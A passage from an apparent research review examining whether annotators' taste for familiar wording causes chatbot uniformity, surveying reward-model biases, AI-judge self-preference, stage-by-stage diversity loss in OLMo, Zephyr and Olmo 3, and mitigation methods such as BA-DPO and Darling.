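All four reward models were trained on Skywork, the collection of preference pairs that Zhang and colleagues also tested. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer used a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* concludes that reward models may amplify slight patterns like these. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

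The figures for lists fit this account, rising from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the scores. However, the training pairs differed in many other ways, so a list often lost to an answer with better content. The figures for jargon don't show amplification, since the reward models' 47.5% is slightly below the 54.4% in the labels. The figure for people judging the rewritten pairs is the outlier. In ordinary answers, technical terms may come with expert content that annotators value. Rewriting adds the terms without the expertise, and a reward model trained mostly on answers that combine the two can't easily distinguish them.

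The labels are not all human choices either, although the paper describes them that way. Skywork includes data from *OffsetBias*, for which Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 3 write deliberately faulty answers and labelled those as the losers. So although the imbalances in Skywork connect the scores to the labels, they don't show how much annotators contributed.

The researchers then retrained the reward models with 500 to 1,000 new pairs of answers per feature. To make them, they found training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. These pairs taught the reward models to prefer the answer without it. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average scores on RewardBench,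 a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models favoured it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | −10.0 points | +4.7 points | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

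Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are too large to attribute to chance. The reward models already scored lists in line with people's preferences, so training them to score lists lower could only make them less accurate on those preferences.

Retraining shows that a modest number of labels can change what a reward model favours. It doesn't show where the original preference came from, because new labels might weaken a preference from the model's earlier training as effectively as one learned from annotators.

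### Common words and inherited tastes

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested wording more directly in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten reward models each score every token in its vocabulary, at least 128,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". More common English words tended to get higher scores. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst".

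Positive words are common in English, which could explain the results for "best" and "greatest". After the researchers accounted for how positive or negative each word was, the relationship remained significant in only two reward models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". Common words also don't reliably score higher than rare ones. One reward model scored "felicity" above lower-case "love", with the rare word "sonder" not far behind.

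Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere exposure effect, but suspect that it comes from the base model rather than from annotators. To build a reward model, developers start with a language model, which already assigns high probability to common words, and train it further on preference pairs. The original probabilities may still affect the reward model's scores.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether reward models inherit biases from the language models they are built on. They trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". Before any tuning, Llama and Gemma already differed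 in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words.

The difference was widest early in reward-model training, narrowed for about a third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. More data also narrowed it, but a substantial reduction took around 100,000 preference pairs or more. Even with that much data, reward models based on a third model, Qwen, still differed from the others.

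These experiments show that reward models trained on the same human labels can inherit different preferences from their starting models. The experiments tested values, so they don't show that reward models also inherit a preference for typical wording. If they do, the reward would include a bonus for such wording even if annotators had no typicality bias. The RLHF optimum depends on the size of that bonus and not on its source, so the police-report joke would gain as much from 0.4 points inherited from Llama as from 0.4 points learned from annotators' choices.

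### When the wording is a dialect

Annotators and language models can differ sharply in how familiar they are with a dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and on what they call White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and translated them into African American Language using rules that its speakers had checked. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

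Mire and colleagues first checked whether reward models still scored the better of two answers higher when everything was translated into African American Language. They did so about 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. In the PIN example, one model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but, after translation, scored the answer that supplied a PIN higher. If the models had only penalised the dialect's wording, both translated answers would have lost points and the better one would still have won, so the drop reflects a failure to judge content in the dialect.

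All 17 reward models scored the same answer higher in mainstream English than in African American Language, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They favoured mainstream answers even when the prompt was in African American Language, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn not to reply in the user's own dialect.

However, the translated answers may have lost points for sounding unnatural. In an earlier check of the pronunciation rules, speakers rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues therefore also scored 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly from Twitter. Six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant preference. These texts had no prompts and don't resemble chatbot answers, which may explain some of the difference. But they avoid the main weakness of the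 translations, and they provide little evidence that reward models generally penalise the dialect.

The experiments show that these preferences exist, at least for translated text, but not that they come from annotators. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the datasets used to train reward models, and suggest that this partly explains the loss of accuracy. A reward model can handle a dialect badly because its training data contains little of it, even if no annotator rejected it.

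Speakers of a dialect may not want a chatbot to use it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard American English. Familiarity to the reader would not predict this result, since the more familiar dialect got the lower ratings. They also cite research on other varieties of English in which preference training affected performance unevenly.

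### Judges and predictable text

Researchers can measure how predictable a text is to the AI judge itself. They usually report this as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the negative of the average log-likelihood per token, so more predictable text has lower perplexity. With the invented probabilities for the coffee jokes, "it got mugged!" has a perplexity of 3.6 and "took a gap year" has a perplexity of 10.8.

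*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) examines why AI judges overrate their own answers. It uses 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another chatbot's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

Wataoka and colleagues then tested whether predictability could explain this kind of bias. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often a judge and human voters each chose the more predictable answer. Four of the six judges they first tested, including two versions of an open model called Vicuna, favoured that answer more strongly than the voters did. So did several Llama models in a later test. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written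 one of the answers. GPT-4 wasn't included because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexity values.

Earlier in 2024, two other teams had found similar patterns. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with experts' ratings. Summaries that GPT-4 gave 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, against 8.15 for those it gave 2. For summaries the experts gave those same scores, the averages were much closer, at 6.36 and 6.80.

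Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, subtracted people's scores from a judge's scores and checked whether the difference rose with the log-likelihood of the whole text. When GPT-3.5 judged sentences written from structured data, the correlation was 0.38. It was higher for data coverage (0.40), which is whether the sentence included all the required facts, than for fluency (0.26). Predictable wording has little to do with coverage, so GPT-3.5 may have scored smooth sentences as more complete than they were.

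Comparing judges with people partly addresses the problem in the HelpSteer regression, because if predictable answers are simply better, people should favour them too. But voters sometimes click carelessly, so a judge that followed quality more consistently than they did would appear to favour predictable text too much. This seems unlikely for a weak judge such as Vicuna, but could matter for GPT-4.

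Another result from Stureborg and colleagues is harder to explain this way. GPT-4 tended to give lower ratings to summaries of less predictable articles, even though it wasn't supposed to judge the articles' wording. The experts' ratings showed no such tendency.

None of the three studies traces the judges' preference for predictable text to human labels. If judges favour such text more than people do, they must have amplified the human preference or acquired some of their own elsewhere. Wataoka and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict their training text better, both in pretraining and when developers tune them on conversations. A judge may also have a poor understanding of the subject of a text it finds hard to predict. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure how strongly the same judge favours predictable text before and after its preference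 training.

### Familiar facts and newer tests

Park and colleagues describe a different tendency, which they call familiar knowledge bias. When a request involves an idiom or a well-known fact, judges tend to favour the answer that repeats common knowledge over the one that follows the instruction. For example, if a user asked for a new ending to "the early bird", a judge with this bias would choose "catches the worm". The bias concerns an answer's content more than its phrasing, although the two are hard to separate in an idiom.

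Park and colleagues found this bias and five others by studying judges' mistakes and then testing whether similar examples caused more mistakes. They assume that such biases come from pretraining and instruction-tuning data, but don't test this. They show that training on counterexamples makes judges more accurate, but the improvement may not extend to other biases. The 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested include both the one that Park and colleagues trained on the counterexamples and the one they started from. On the translated answers, these two models favoured mainstream English to almost the same degree, by 0.68 and 0.71 standard deviations.

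Tests suggest that predictability explains only some of what judges favour. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) paired English answers with Chinese ones and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference, which account for about 9% to 16% of the variation. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

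*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether judges still overrate their own answers when all the answers are highly predictable. It measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the quarter of answers most predictable to the judges, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for medical questions. Predictability could therefore explain nearly all of the self-preference in medicine, but not in programming. The programming result is uncertain, because a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable within that quarter.

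*Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that how much a judge favours its own work depends on the style of the answers and the data used to train the judge after the base-model stage. But that data can include example answers and labels from other models, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of annotators' choices.

The difference between AI judges and people can be especially large in creative writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated stories by human authors and by AI about equally on most qualities, while an AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories and gave all of them full marks for originality. The comparison didn't measure how predictable the stories were, so the judge may have favoured something else in them. But a developer who used its ratings as preference labels would train a chatbot toward AI-style stories that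 human readers did not clearly prefer.

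## Is annotators' taste the main cause of uniform output?

If annotators' choices were the main reason chatbots' answers are so similar, models should lose most of their variety when developers train them on preference pairs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes earlier, so those comparisons can't explain any variety lost then. Annotators' taste may still contribute to that earlier loss, because people or older chatbots write the example answers used in SFT, and those answers may already reflect what raters like.

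Some developers of open models have published a copy of the model after each stage of training, so researchers can compare the copies to see where the output loses variety. Several researchers did this in 2026, and they disagree about which stage matters most.

### Stories from each stage

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Arman Nik Khah and Arvin Bahreini gave seven such copies ten prompts and had each copy write 20 very short stories per prompt. Four were versions of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3: the base model and the copies saved after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning. The other three were the base model Mistral-7B and the two stages of Zephyr, which its developers made from Mistral-7B with SFT and then DPO.

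The researchers scored each model family's stories with the other family's base model. The score was the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a lower score means a more predictable story. Stories by Zephyr's base model scored 2.105. The score was 24.9% below that level after SFT and 24.0% below it after DPO. OLMo-2's score was 9.2% below its base level after SFT and 7.0% below it after DPO. In both families, the stories became more predictable at SFT, and DPO did not make them any more predictable.

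The researchers also scored each story with the final model from its own family and subtracted the base model's score. A negative result means training made that kind of story more predictable to the family. For OLMo-2, the result fell from +0.434 for base stories to −0.121 after SFT and −0.567 after DPO. For Zephyr, it fell from +0.243 to −0.139 and −0.325. The order was the same in all ten prompts. Some of this drop is expected, because a model gives high probability to its own stories and Zephyr's final model wrote the DPO stories it scored. But neither of the models that scored OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories had written them, and the drop between those two stages is still large.

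DPO therefore changed the writing, mostly toward a style that is predictable to tuned models but not to an outside base model. Part of that style is common to chatbots in general. When the researchers subtracted the part that was also predictable to the other family's trained model, about two thirds of OLMo-2's change across the stages remained, and a little under half of Zephyr's. A family-specific style like this could include "Elara", but it is harder to explain by annotators rewarding phrases that everyone already knows.

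### The same models as judges

If preference training had made these models favor predictable writing, they might also favor it when choosing between stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini had every copy compare 200 pairs of stories by the other model family and recorded the probability it gave each answer, averaged over both orders of presentation. They then estimated how far that probability shifted toward the more predictable story, after adjusting for story length.

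When asked which of two stories was better, the OLMo-2 versions leaned slightly toward the more predictable one at every training stage, including before any tuning. The Zephyr versions did not, and after DPO they leaned, if anything, toward the less predictable one. The estimated lean toward predictable stories did not grow by as much as one percentage point after training in either family. The study's 95% upper bound on that growth is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differ most in predictability. By comparison, raters with the α of 0.57 estimated from HelpSteer would favour the more predictable story in an average pair by about 6 points.

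This is only weak evidence about annotators. Each pair contained stories from two different training stages, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to distinguish from a dislike of later-stage ones. When the researchers adjusted for stage, the slight preference of OLMo-2's last two copies reversed. A model could also learn from DPO to write a certain way without learning to pick that kind of writing when asked to judge.

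Training changed the judges in other ways. Length and presentation order influenced the final copies more than they influenced the base models when the question was which story was "more creative". All the trained copies also failed a check that both base models passed, which was to choose a story over the same words in random order. Zephyr's SFT copy chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Every copy passed when the question used "better" instead.

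### Three failed attempts at a cleaner test

A fair test would use two stories by the same model that are equally good and differ only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce such pairs with Zephyr's final model. They decided in advance that the stories meant to be less predictable must each score at least 3 out of 5 for coherence and have a median score of at least 4.

Researchers first asked the model for a story to which it would assign a probability below 10%. Only 11 of 29 pairs differed in the intended direction. The model wrote about apocalypses and hidden rooms, subjects to which a base model may assign a high probability in a very short story.

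Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 worked better, making the story less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs. The two researchers then rated four of those pairs without knowing which story was which. The stories written at 1.0 all got 5 for coherence, while those written at 1.3 got 2, 3, 4 and 4. In the lowest-rated story, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", but a character wonders how the river can be missing from the map.

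Finally, they looked for ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. In the four pairs that differed most, the less predictable stories scored 4.5, 4, 2 and 1. The raters thought the story that scored 4.5 was better and more creative than its partner, so unusual stories could succeed, but too many of them became incoherent.

The raters preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. This supports the innocent explanation of the HelpSteer result, that annotators choose typical answers because those answers make more sense. But log-likelihood didn't identify the flaws themselves. Only one of seven sentences that broke a story's logic was among the most surprising quarter of sentences in its story, so removing the improbable sentences wouldn't have repaired the stories.

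Eight pairs are very few, and both raters also wrote the paper. The main study is small too. It used ten prompts and models of 7 billion parameters, and it cut stories off at 220 tokens. A stronger model might well write strange stories that are coherent.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Predictable stories aren't necessarily similar to one another, so measuring variety directly is useful. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had 13 versions of Olmo 3 give 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average distance between the answers to each prompt.

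Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. On average, the Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT. DPO removed another 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. The Instruct version lost 38% at SFT, another 23 points at DPO and 5 more in reinforcement learning. Both ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety.

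Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the example answers. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the examples for Think, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. The developers also started Instruct's SFT from the version of Think that had already been through SFT. That second round raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%, so SFT can restore variety as well as reduce it.

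For story prompts, most of the loss of variety came at SFT, which accounted for 78% of Instruct's loss and 88% of Think's. DPO accounted for 15% and 10%. The base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 different ones, and the tuned models' to about 2.6. The tuned models' stories were also better according to an AI judge, which preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

On the same prompts, Think's stories grew closer in meaning, but its score for the variety of its word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. If annotators' liking for familiar phrasing were the main cause, we would expect wording to narrow at least as much as content. However, the score also falls when a text repeats itself, and base models can get stuck in loops, so part of the rise may only mean that the tuned model had stopped looping.

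Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test, because the base model's variety was largely mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. Stories and jokes can't be checked this way because they have no correct answers.

Some versions of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or preference pairs. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but their stories did no better than the base model's in the AI judge's comparisons.

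### A study that blames DPO

Liu (2026) concludes in *The Alignment Tax* that DPO, not SFT, causes the loss. Liu tested the same Mistral and Zephyr models that Nik Khah and Bahreini used. Each model gave ten short answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of letters.

The base model's ten answers to a question never all fell into a single group, but this happened for 1.5% of questions after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Those percentages represent only three and eight questions, so the contrast rests on very few cases. Liu also reports the average number of different answers per question, which uses all 200 questions. It fell from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and to 8.01 at DPO, so by this measure the two stages reduced variety by almost the same amount.

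A second series of models, Tulu 3, fits Liu's conclusion even less well. Its average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning. Liu found the largest loss in Qwen3-14B, whose average fell from 9.26 before tuning to 3.58 after it. The developers haven't published a copy from after SFT, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage caused the loss. Mozo Quesada and colleagues nevertheless cite Liu for the general claim that SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it.

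Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity stage by stage and, according to Liu, saw it fall from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO. That drop is much larger than the one DPO caused in Zephyr's answers, and it supports the view that preference tuning does real harm to diversity. Whether it caused most of the loss depends on how far above 20.8% the base model started. Zhang and colleagues also write that SFT can limit diversity, and in one passage they call typicality bias "one pervasive cause" of mode collapse, which allows for other causes.

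### Why the results conflict

| Study | Models and task | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is the Judge Its Twin?* | Zephyr, stories | Surprise per token | 2.11 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| *Is the Judge Its Twin?* | OLMo-2, stories | Surprise per token | 1.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 |
| Liu | Zephyr, TruthfulQA | Different answers out of ten | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct, TruthfulQA | Distance in meaning | 0.353 | 0.327 | 0.158 |
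| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct, stories | Distance in meaning | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 |

Differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement. On TruthfulQA, Olmo 3 Instruct lost little variety at SFT and a lot at DPO, consistent with Liu's conclusion. On stories, the same model lost a lot at SFT and little at DPO. Preference tuning may teach a model to settle on one answer to a factual question, which is often what people want, while SFT may teach it what a story looks like.

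Measured uniformity also depends on how researchers group answers and how long the answers can be. When Liu grouped Qwen3-14B's answers by shared letters, 40% of 790 questions had only one distinct answer. Grouping them by embeddings raised the figure to 79%, because many answers made the same point in different words. On a set of 50 questions, the share with a single distinct answer fell from 32% to 8% when Liu let the model write 200 tokens instead of 40.

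Surprise per token measures something else again. Rearranging the earlier split of the KL divergence shows that the average surprise of a writer's text to an outside model has two parts:

surprise = entropy of the writer + KL(writer ‖ outside model)

The first part is small when the writer keeps producing the same few texts, and the second grows as the writer's habits diverge from the outside model's predictions. A chatbot that told the same bizarre story every time would have no variety but could still score high on surprise.

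This may explain how DPO could reduce the variety of Zephyr's answers without making its stories more predictable to an outside model. Liu also measured entropy token by token, which fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after SFT and to 0.776 after DPO. If entropy also fell in the stories, the surprise score could stay level only if the stories were also becoming more peculiar to Zephyr. The comparison with the family's own trained model suggests that they were.

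Dividing the loss between stages is also problematic, because DPO has less variety left to remove when SFT has already removed most of it. Think and Instruct lost their variety at different points, yet ended at nearly the same level. Only 10% of Think's loss on stories came at DPO, but DPO might have taken a more varied model down to the same level by itself.

### Templates and borrowed answers

Another possible cause is the chat template, the fixed set of markers that tells a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that structured templates significantly reduce the range of topics and meanings in tuned models' answers, compared with a simpler prompt. That seems plausible, since these markers appear mostly during tuning and a model could learn to treat them as a cue for its assistant style. But answers can also lose variety without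 a template. Nik Khah and Bahreini used a plain prompt, and their models' stories still became more predictable at SFT.

Training on other models' answers is a stronger candidate. Suppose a developer asks an existing chatbot for thousands of coffee jokes to use as SFT examples, and 90% of them are the police-report joke. A new model that imitates those examples well will tell that joke about 90% of the time, even though no annotator has compared any answers. Someone else may then train another model on the new model's answers.

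Borrowing of this kind could explain why chatbots from different companies resemble one another. Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of their 11 overused words in 88.3% of the stories from all four models. It seems unlikely that each company's annotators separately developed a preference for lighthouses. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people judged stories by language models to be more alike than stories that human writers had posted on Reddit for the same prompts. The result held across model families, sizes and kinds of post-training. But the human stories were presumably by many different people, and even an untuned model might vary less than they do.

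If the chatbot that supplied the coffee jokes had learned to repeat one joke because its own annotators preferred it, the new model would pick up those annotators' taste during SFT. A stage-by-stage comparison would then attribute the loss of variety to SFT.

### How much is left for annotators?

For stories, preference tuning with DPO accounts for 10% to 15% of the variety that Olmo 3 lost, and for none of the drop in surprise in Zephyr and OLMo-2. For factual questions, it accounts for about half of the loss in Zephyr and 71% in Olmo 3 Instruct. A preference for familiar wording can explain only part of these shares, because they include all the effects of preference tuning, such as favouring accurate answers and amplifying whatever the majority likes.

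The preferences used to train these models didn't come from people. Zephyr's developers used UltraFeedback, which was labeled by GPT-4. Olmo 3's developers used the pairs described earlier, each with one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, and for Instruct they added pairs judged by GPT models.

Zephyr still allows a rough check on the theory, since GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback lean toward typical answers about as much as the human ratings in HelpSteer-v2 do. If the typicality of a model's stories follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the formula for the RLHF optimum implies that the bias should lower their average surprise by (α/β)s². Zephyr's DPO used a β of 0.1. With an α of 0.57, the drop should be about 0.06 nats per token if s is 0.1, and 0.23 if s is 0.2. Average surprise, as measured by the outside model, instead rose by about 0.02. Training may have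 stopped short of the optimum, and other things that GPT-4 rewarded may have made the stories less typical.

Commercial chatbots could be different, because some developers have paid people to make large numbers of comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A 2024 paper by Kirk and colleagues, cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, found that RLHF reduced the diversity of answers compared with SFT alone. But there seem to be no published figures on how diversity changes between training stages in a current commercial model.

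The evidence doesn't support calling annotators' taste the main cause of uniform output. In creative writing, where the typicality theory should apply best, the direct effect of preference comparisons seems to account for less than half of the lost variety, and a preference for familiar wording can explain only part of that effect. The indirect effect could be larger, since annotators may have shaped the chatbots whose answers newer models imitate, but nobody has measured it. To measure the direct effect of annotators' taste, researchers could train two copies of one SFT model on human preference pairs, choosing one copy's pairs so that the preferred answers are no more typical than the rejected ones. If typicality bias matters, that copy should keep more variety.

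## What can reduce the effect?

Developers can change how annotators compare answers, how a model learns from those comparisons, or how people prompt the finished chatbot. Changes to annotation address the suspected cause most directly, but researchers seem to have tested them least.

### Changing how people choose

One easy change would be to count ties, which OpenAI's researchers dropped when training InstructGPT. Imagine that 100 annotators compare the two coffee jokes, 50 mark a tie, and the others split 30 to 20 in favour of the police-report joke. Without the ties, the best-fitting difference in scores is still 0.4. If the developers counted each tie as half a vote for each joke, the split would be 55 to 45 and the difference would fall to 0.2.

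A broader pool of annotators helps only if their tastes differ. Annotators in Lagos and London may know different phrases, so some of their preferences could cancel out, but both groups have probably heard plenty of question-and-pun jokes. Even partial disagreement may not help much. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, simulated 60 annotators who judged answers signed with different first names. Two groups of 20 tended to favour one kind of name, and the third group tended to favour the other. When two answers differed only in the name, the kind favoured by the two groups won about 67% of the votes. DPO then raised the share of a small chatbot's signatures that used this kind of name from 52% to 99%.

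Expert annotators might simply find different phrasing familiar. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Juzek and Ward compared different groups of annotators, so their results don't show whether poets would have a weaker preference for typical poems than other readers do.

Developers could also ask annotators to rate originality separately from helpfulness, then add that rating to the reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a tuning method that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness, so such ratings would fit into an existing approach. Their weight is difficult to choose. If familiarity gives the police-report joke an extra 0.4 points, an originality bonus of 0.4 for the cold-brew joke cancels it. A bonus of 0.5 overshoots by 0.1, which multiplies the odds in favour of the cold-brew joke by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 148 at β = 0.02. The ratings should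 probably come from people, because an AI judge gave full marks for originality to every AI story it read.

Another option is to show annotators only pairs of answers to which a base model assigns equal probability. The bias term is then the same for both answers, so typicality can't explain the annotators' choices. But the reward model would never be trained on a choice between a typical answer and an unusual one, and might keep whatever preference it inherited from its own base model. Answers that are equally probable under the model could also differ in how familiar they are to the annotator. The studies of typicality bias discussed so far don't test this approach.

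### Subtracting typicality from the reward

If the reward includes α points for each unit of log-likelihood, the obvious correction is to subtract them:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · ℓ(x, y)

Here ℓ is again the average log-likelihood per token, and λ is the strength of the correction. If α also refers to the per-token average and λ equals α, the bias disappears and only true quality remains. But the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 may partly reflect true quality, such as clarity, in which case the correction would remove that too.

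Suppose that when a reference model explains why bread rises, 90% of its explanations are clear and 10% are muddled. The muddled explanations have an average log-likelihood 0.5 nats per token lower, and annotators score them 0.285 points lower only because they are muddled. A regression on these choices would give an α of 0.57, even though no annotator prefers typical wording. At β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum would cut the share of muddled explanations from 10% to about 0.6%. The correction would remove the 0.285-point penalty, so the share would stay at 10%.

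If half of the estimated α were bias, the right λ would be half as large. Ferrara and colleagues' theory shows that developers need information besides the votes to find out how much of α is bias.

### Adjusting for a bias that annotators share

Ferrara and colleagues' method, Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), starts with a feature that the developer names in advance, such as length or formatting. Each annotator k gets a number, θ_k, for how strongly they favour that feature. The method adds it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

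P(k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k(d(A) − d(B))))

Here d is 1 for an answer that has the feature and 0 for one that doesn't. Training replaces the scores r with the chatbot's own probabilities, as in ordinary DPO, and adjusts the chatbot and the θ values together.

With a θ of 1, an annotator would choose the answer with the feature 73% of the time if the two answers were equally good. At the start of training, a win for that answer gets a weight of 0.27 instead of DPO's 0.5, because the bias already explains much of the result. A win for the other answer gets 0.73. If both answers have the feature, or neither does, the method treats the pair as DPO would.

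The researchers also tested BA-DPO on simulated votes from annotators with known biases. They added signatures to the answers in UltraFeedback, using first names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. The reference models used each kind of name about equally often. A model with half a billion parameters signed with women's names 96% of the time after DPO, but 55% of the time after BA-DPO. Across both kinds of bias and two models, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused, with no clear loss of quality as rated by an AI judge. The test favoured BA-DPO because the votes were generated with the same formula that BA-DPO fits.

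Real annotators' bias was harder to correct. Ferrara and colleagues used the MultiPref dataset, which records which of 227 annotators made each choice, and had 30,847 judgments after dropping ties. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from an average of 289 tokens to 385. With BA-DPO, the average was 335 or 341 tokens, depending on the version, so the increase was about half as large. BA-DPO also roughly halved the increase with an 8-billion-parameter model.

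Longer answers are sometimes better, so nobody knows how long the answers should have been. Ferrara and colleagues therefore also checked whether the chatbot's implied scores predicted annotators' choices better when the answers differed in length than when they didn't. They should if the chatbot has learned the annotators' liking for length. For the smaller model, the difference was 12.6 percentage points after DPO and at most 1.9 after BA-DPO. An older method that penalises length directly shortened the answers more, but the scores then predicted choices worse when the answers differed in length, which suggests that the method had taught the chatbot to favour short answers.

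In the formatting test, DPO barely changed how often the chatbot used Markdown, the markup for headings and bold type, so there was little effect to remove. The same check on implied scores showed a 6.6-point advantage for the smaller model after DPO and almost none after BA-DPO.

These experiments did not test BA-DPO on familiar wording, but its formula also allows features that vary by degree. A developer could use log-likelihood for d, and θ would then play the role of α. But Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine only how annotators differ. Raising every θ by 1 and lowering the reward for the feature by 1 leaves every predicted vote unchanged. A developer therefore cannot tell from the votes whether typical answers are better or all annotators are equally biased toward them.

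By default, the method keeps the feature about as common as it was in the reference model. For familiar wording, this would stop preference tuning from strengthening the chatbot's habits but wouldn't undo habits from supervised fine-tuning. A developer can choose a different target, or estimate the shared bias using annotators known to be unbiased. Such annotators would probably be hard to find for familiar wording, since every reader finds some phrases familiar.

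The differences between annotators could still be used to test the conjecture about annotators' own English. If annotators from Nigeria and Britain judged the same pairs, BA-DPO could estimate whether one group likes "delve" more, using the word as the feature. Nobody would have to decide whether "delve" makes an answer better.

### Rewarding variety and banning phrases

Some methods reward variety directly, whatever made the answers similar. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces one called Darling. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, and a classifier groups them by meaning. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

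In a group of eight coffee jokes, six might be versions of the police-report joke. Each of those differs from only two of the other seven jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/7. A cold-brew joke that appears once keeps its full score. If the police-report joke has a quality score of 0.9 and the cold-brew joke has 0.6, their rewards are 0.26 and 0.60. If training made the cold-brew joke common, its advantage would shrink, so the method shouldn't replace one favourite with another.

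In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) compared Darling with Diversified GRPO, which instead multiplies quality by an answer's average distance in meaning from the rest of its group. They trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with each method and had each trained version write 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They also tried both methods with an extra reward for departing from what the original model would write.

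| Training | Different answers out of 64 | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 18.1 | 90.5 |
| Darling | 20.5 | 93.6 |
| Diversified GRPO | 37.1 | 87.5 |
| Darling, extra reward for departure | 28.1 | 88.4 |
| Diversified GRPO, extra reward for departure | 33.4 | 77.3 |

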